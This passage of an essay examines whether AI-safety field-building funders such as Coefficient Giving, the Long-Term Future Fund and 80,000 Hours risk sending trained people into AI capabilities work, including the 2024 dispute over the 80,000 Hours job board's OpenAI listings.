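Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team made at least $150 million in grants in 2025. It has 11 staff, about a third of the people who make AI grants there. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal names MATS, BlueDot, Constellation and 80,000 Hours among the team's biggest grantees, but does not give amounts.

In an appendix on possible harms, Bergal mentions misrepresenting important ideas to the public, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, and empowering people who end up making the field worse. Bergal's example of a substantial negative is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The list doesn't include graduates who go into capabilities work, though one could stretch the last item to cover them.

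A reader raised the omission in the comments, calling the pipeline into capabilities "my big concern". Someone, probably Bergal, replied that they expected most programs to have an "extremely favorable" ratio of people meaningfully added to work on catastrophic risks to meaningful acceleration of capabilities, but gave no figures. That expectation may well be right, since the earlier arithmetic favors MATS under every published guess for k, but the funder could ask its grantees for the data instead of relying on it. Bergal invited readers who see harm as the main point of disagreement to discuss it in person, which doesn't help anyone who wants to check the reasoning.

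Coefficient Giving's current interests may reduce the problem. The projects Bergal would most like to see include writing and videos about AI risk, student retreats, events that bring opposing camps together, and workshops for policymakers and journalists. None is a machine learning bootcamp. Bergal also thinks that many people being hired by larger organizations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by starting or helping to start a capacity-building organization. This advice would draw some people away from a lab, but Bergal's reason is that one recruiter can bring in many researchers. If the new organizations train engineers, more graduates will eventually reach the labs.

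Funders also have personal and financial ties to the labs. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A commenter on Bergal's post expected Anthropic donors to give much more money to AI safety soon. These ties don't show that anyone's judgment is biased, and a donor who got rich at Anthropic may be very worried about AI. But such a donor would find it awkward to fund a program on condition that its graduates not work at Anthropic.

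### The Long-Term Future Fund

A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund was asked to show that donating to the fund was definitely good for the world. Speaking only for themselves, they answered that "such a claim wouldn't be true" and that the most obvious way the fund could do harm was by advancing capabilities more than safety. Some of the fund's grantees go on to work at labs such as Anthropic and DeepMind.

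The grantmaker weakly to moderately believed that safety work at the big labs was a good or even great idea, but was "fairly against" taking other jobs there. People often defend those jobs as a way to gain skills. The grantmaker doubted that they taught much more than an ordinary machine learning job, such as working on Google's advertising or Tesla's collision detection, which would do less to speed up frontier AI.

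The comment also explains why funding many programs may not spread the risk. The grantmaker thought that hardly any project aimed at the long-term future has more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing good overall, and compared making grants to tossing coins slightly weighted in one's favor. Suppose a fund makes 100 equally important grants, each with a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing the same amount of harm. If the results are independent, the chance that the fund does net harm is only about 2%. If they all depend on the same assumption, that chance is 40%.

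The grantmaker thought that grants were highly, though far from completely, correlated. For example, nearly all fieldbuilding could turn out to advance capabilities more than alignment, because the projects are based on the same beliefs. A funder that supports MATS, ARENA and a dozen similar programs is therefore relying heavily on one judgment, that the benefit of adding skilled people to safety outweighs what the labs gain. One very bad grant could also cancel out many good ones, for example if an alumnus founds a frontier lab.

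The fund's grantmakers flag projects that might advance capabilities, and this grantmaker guessed that they were more careful about it than most or all other large funders with similar aims. But the fund had not tracked past harm well, and the grantmaker couldn't name its ten worst grants, though the fund was working on that. The comment describes no rule against supporting people who plan to join a lab, and Bergal describes none at Coefficient Giving.

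### The job board dispute

80,000 Hours has faced the most specific demands. A listing on its job board suggests that people who care about AI risk think the job is worth taking. In early 2024, a critic complained in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that the board called its jobs "handpicked" without warning about risky past behavior by OpenAI and Anthropic.

80,000 Hours replied that working at a lab could be the best step for some of its readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs. It removed one listing, for a prompt engineer and librarian. It also restored the links to its article on lab work in the company descriptions, after accidentally deleting them a few weeks earlier.

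After the OpenAI resignations in spring 2024, 80,000 Hours limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, dropping jobs with a looser connection to safety. In July 2024, Raemon called for removing the rest in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI, but thought this took unusual skill and a clear plan for dealing with the company, and that a public job board would mostly reach people who had neither.

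The job board's manager answered that a listing was not an endorsement and that the remaining jobs still seemed valuable. The manager would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI gave it a less safety-focused goal. Raemon objected that this meant trusting OpenAI's descriptions of its own teams, even though the company had already failed to deliver the computing power it promised for safety. After reading an advertisement for an alignment researcher, Raemon estimated a 60% chance that it was really a capabilities job with "token lip service to alignment".

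Another commenter asked who would do good work in an OpenAI safety job but would hear about it only through the job board. Almost anyone qualified already knows that OpenAI is hiring, except possibly security specialists. A defender of the board agreed but said this also means the listing does little harm. Both points seem right, which leaves the listing's effect on people who are already considering OpenAI and take it as encouragement. Those people are probably less certain of their reasons for going, which favors Raemon's side.

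About a month later, the board changed its description of OpenAI to say that it would "post" opportunities there instead of recommending them, and it linked to concerns about the company. Raemon called this an improvement. 80,000 Hours also revised its general advice. In 2023 it had called the top labs "reasonably inclined towards safety", but the 2024 version said that events since then had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about working for them. The cuts applied only to OpenAI, however. One critic, who had first emailed the staff more than a year earlier, counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board.

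In a later discussion, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board rejected the most common replaceability argument, saying that the board would not list a job it considered harmful in the hope that a safety-minded person would do less damage than whoever else got it. The manager said the board might list a job in which the average hire would make the world worse but one of its readers would make it better, but couldn't think of an example. If 80,000 Hours came to accept the argument for putting safety-minded people on capabilities teams, that exception would cover those jobs.

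The board has since focused more on AI. Its manager announced in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It still lists junior jobs in those areas, partly because they can teach skills that people could later use on AI. The announcement contains no new rule about frontier labs, and the organization's review of lab work still links to a list of openings at those labs. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has also listed an alignment research job at OpenAI as a route to "direct high impact on an important cause".

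### Have graduates gone anywhere different?

No published figures show that any of these changes has reduced the number of graduates who go into capabilities. MATS's survey and its later ratio are too different to show a trend.

80,000 Hours could more easily measure the effect of its own changes. It reports that about 88% of people who have used its job board since a 2025 change of strategy clicked only or mostly on jobs related to advanced AI. It could use similar records to count how many people opened lab listings before and after the 2024 cuts, though fewer clicks wouldn't prove that fewer people joined OpenAI. The effect is probably small anyway. By the earlier estimate, keeping ten people off OpenAI's capabilities teams would delay dangerous AI by about a day and a half.

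Funders could probably do more by paying people to stay in safety. A commenter on Bergal's post suggested insuring people who try to start fieldbuilding projects, with a stipend of $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find another decent job. Funders could offer something similar to graduates who are still looking for safety work. Paying 50 of them $5,000 a month for a year would cost $3 million, or 2% of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. That might keep people who would otherwise leave when their grants ran out, but it would do little to keep someone whom a lab has offered several times as much.
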